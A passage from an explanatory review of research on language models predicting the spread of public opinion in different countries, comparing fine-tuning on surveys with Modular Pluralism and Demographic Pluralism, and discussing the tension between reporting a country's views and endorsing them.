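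Most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the country, since the model kept between 76 and 89% of it when the prompt named a random country. The model had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions, which would also explain why it did only slightly worse on new countries. All seven models' predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested new questions and new topics but no new countries. The data came from American opinion polls, and the model was a small version of Llama 3.2. Fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions outside the training data. In another experiment, training on one topic improved predictions on almost every other topic. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID and testing on trust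 in institutions.

Part of this gain may come from the model becoming less confident rather than from learning about opinions. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A model that becomes less confident after training on questions about religion will also do better on questions about technology. Comparing the cross-topic results with this adjustment would show how much the model had learned about how opinions on different topics are related.

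The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion polls did worse on a general-knowledge test. Another copy, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that test but began telling jokes without their punchlines.

### Building a country from groups

Another approach prompts a language model to answer from several points of view and averages the results. It needs no survey answers from the country.

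*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses six small "community" models, trained on news and social media from the left, the centre and the right. Each generates a comment on the question. The main model takes one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer, and the system averages these probabilities. But left and right may not be the main division in every country, and a single comment represents each community.

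In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict the range of opinion in a country by simulating people from its demographic groups. For each question, a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity, if any, to consider alongside age and gender. The system combines these characteristics into groups, such as Muslim women over 65, and removes implausible combinations. It then generates a fictional person for each group and two or three different opinions that person might hold. The main model predicts a distribution of answers from each opinion, and the system averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

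In an example from Pakistan, people were asked whether protecting the environment should come before growth and jobs. Their answers, from complete agreement to complete disagreement, split 30, 30, 23 and 16%. Modular Pluralism predicted 24, 50, 9 and 17%, partly because most of its communities favoured agreement. One community model generated a reply saying it was an AI and had no country of origin. Demographic Pluralism predicted 28, 32, 23 and 17%. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method, so it isn't typical.

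The full test covered 28,763 question-country pairs. Across four main models, Demographic Pluralism's Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4 to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's, including on a subset of health and environment questions. The next table gives the distances for one main model, Mistral-7B, with countries grouped by income and development.

| Resource level | Country named in the prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
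|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3249 | 0.3379 | 0.2851 |
| Medium | 0.3145 | 0.3204 | 0.2840 |
| Low | 0.3367 | 0.3268 | 0.2982 |

Demographic Pluralism did best at every resource level, but low-resource countries gained least. Their distance fell by 8.8%, from 0.3268 to 0.2982, compared with 15.6% for high-resource countries. Modular Pluralism had been slightly more accurate for low-resource countries than for high-resource ones, whereas Demographic Pluralism was more accurate for high-resource countries. On the health and environment subset, the improvement was 16.1% in high-resource countries and 3.4% in low-resource ones.

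Weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population gave slightly worse results than weighting them equally. This is surprising if the invented groups resemble real ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger groups had larger errors, but on the full test the correlation between size and error was never above 0.06. Equal weights may instead help by mixing in more varied opinions, which spreads the prediction more evenly over the answers. Comparing the method with a prediction that splits people equally among the answers would test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

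Some evidence suggests that the groups contain real information. Wu and colleagues used survey records to reconstruct real answers for 79% of the groups. Writing several opinions per group instead of one brought the predictions for these groups 30% closer to the real answers. Groups within a country seem worth modelling, since *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, across Europe, country and personal characteristics explained similar amounts of the variation in how well language models matched individuals' values.

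Real survey answers can still work better than invented people. On questions outside the training data, Mistral-7B had a distance of 0.217 after survey training with the method of Cao and colleagues, compared with 0.292 with Demographic Pluralism. Demographic Pluralism had the lower distance with the other three main models, but the survey training had probably gone wrong for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, which had a distance of 0.539 with that training and 0.394 without it.

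### Representing a view or endorsing it

Matching a country's opinions isn't always desirable. The training behind *PLURAL* reduced the error on most of the nine GLOBE dimensions but hardly changed it for gender egalitarianism. *PLURAL* suggests that the models' safety training prevented a larger improvement. To match some countries better, a model might have to endorse unequal rights to work for men and women. This explanation is plausible but untested. The error for humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity, increased, and safety training is a less obvious reason for that.

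The conflict also appears in the dataset. If a survey participant thought men had a stronger claim to jobs than women did, the language model wrote a reply defending that view and marked it as preferred. The researchers leave it to others to decide how to handle such cases.

One of Ziaei's test questions was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained Tülu model answered 1 for all 1,544 participants, while the real average in Kenya was 3.44. Although 1 is the right answer as advice, using it as a forecast of Kenyan opinion could mislead a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence into thinking that nobody needed persuading.

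A model can report what people in Kenya say when someone asks about Kenyan opinion and give its own answer when someone asks what to do, as long as it keeps the two tasks separate. The *PLURAL* data combine them, because the requests ask for personal advice and the instructions for generating replies were to take sides. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and recommends official channels. That advice may reflect the survey participant's opinion of strikes, but a worker in the same country with the opposite view would receive the same advice.
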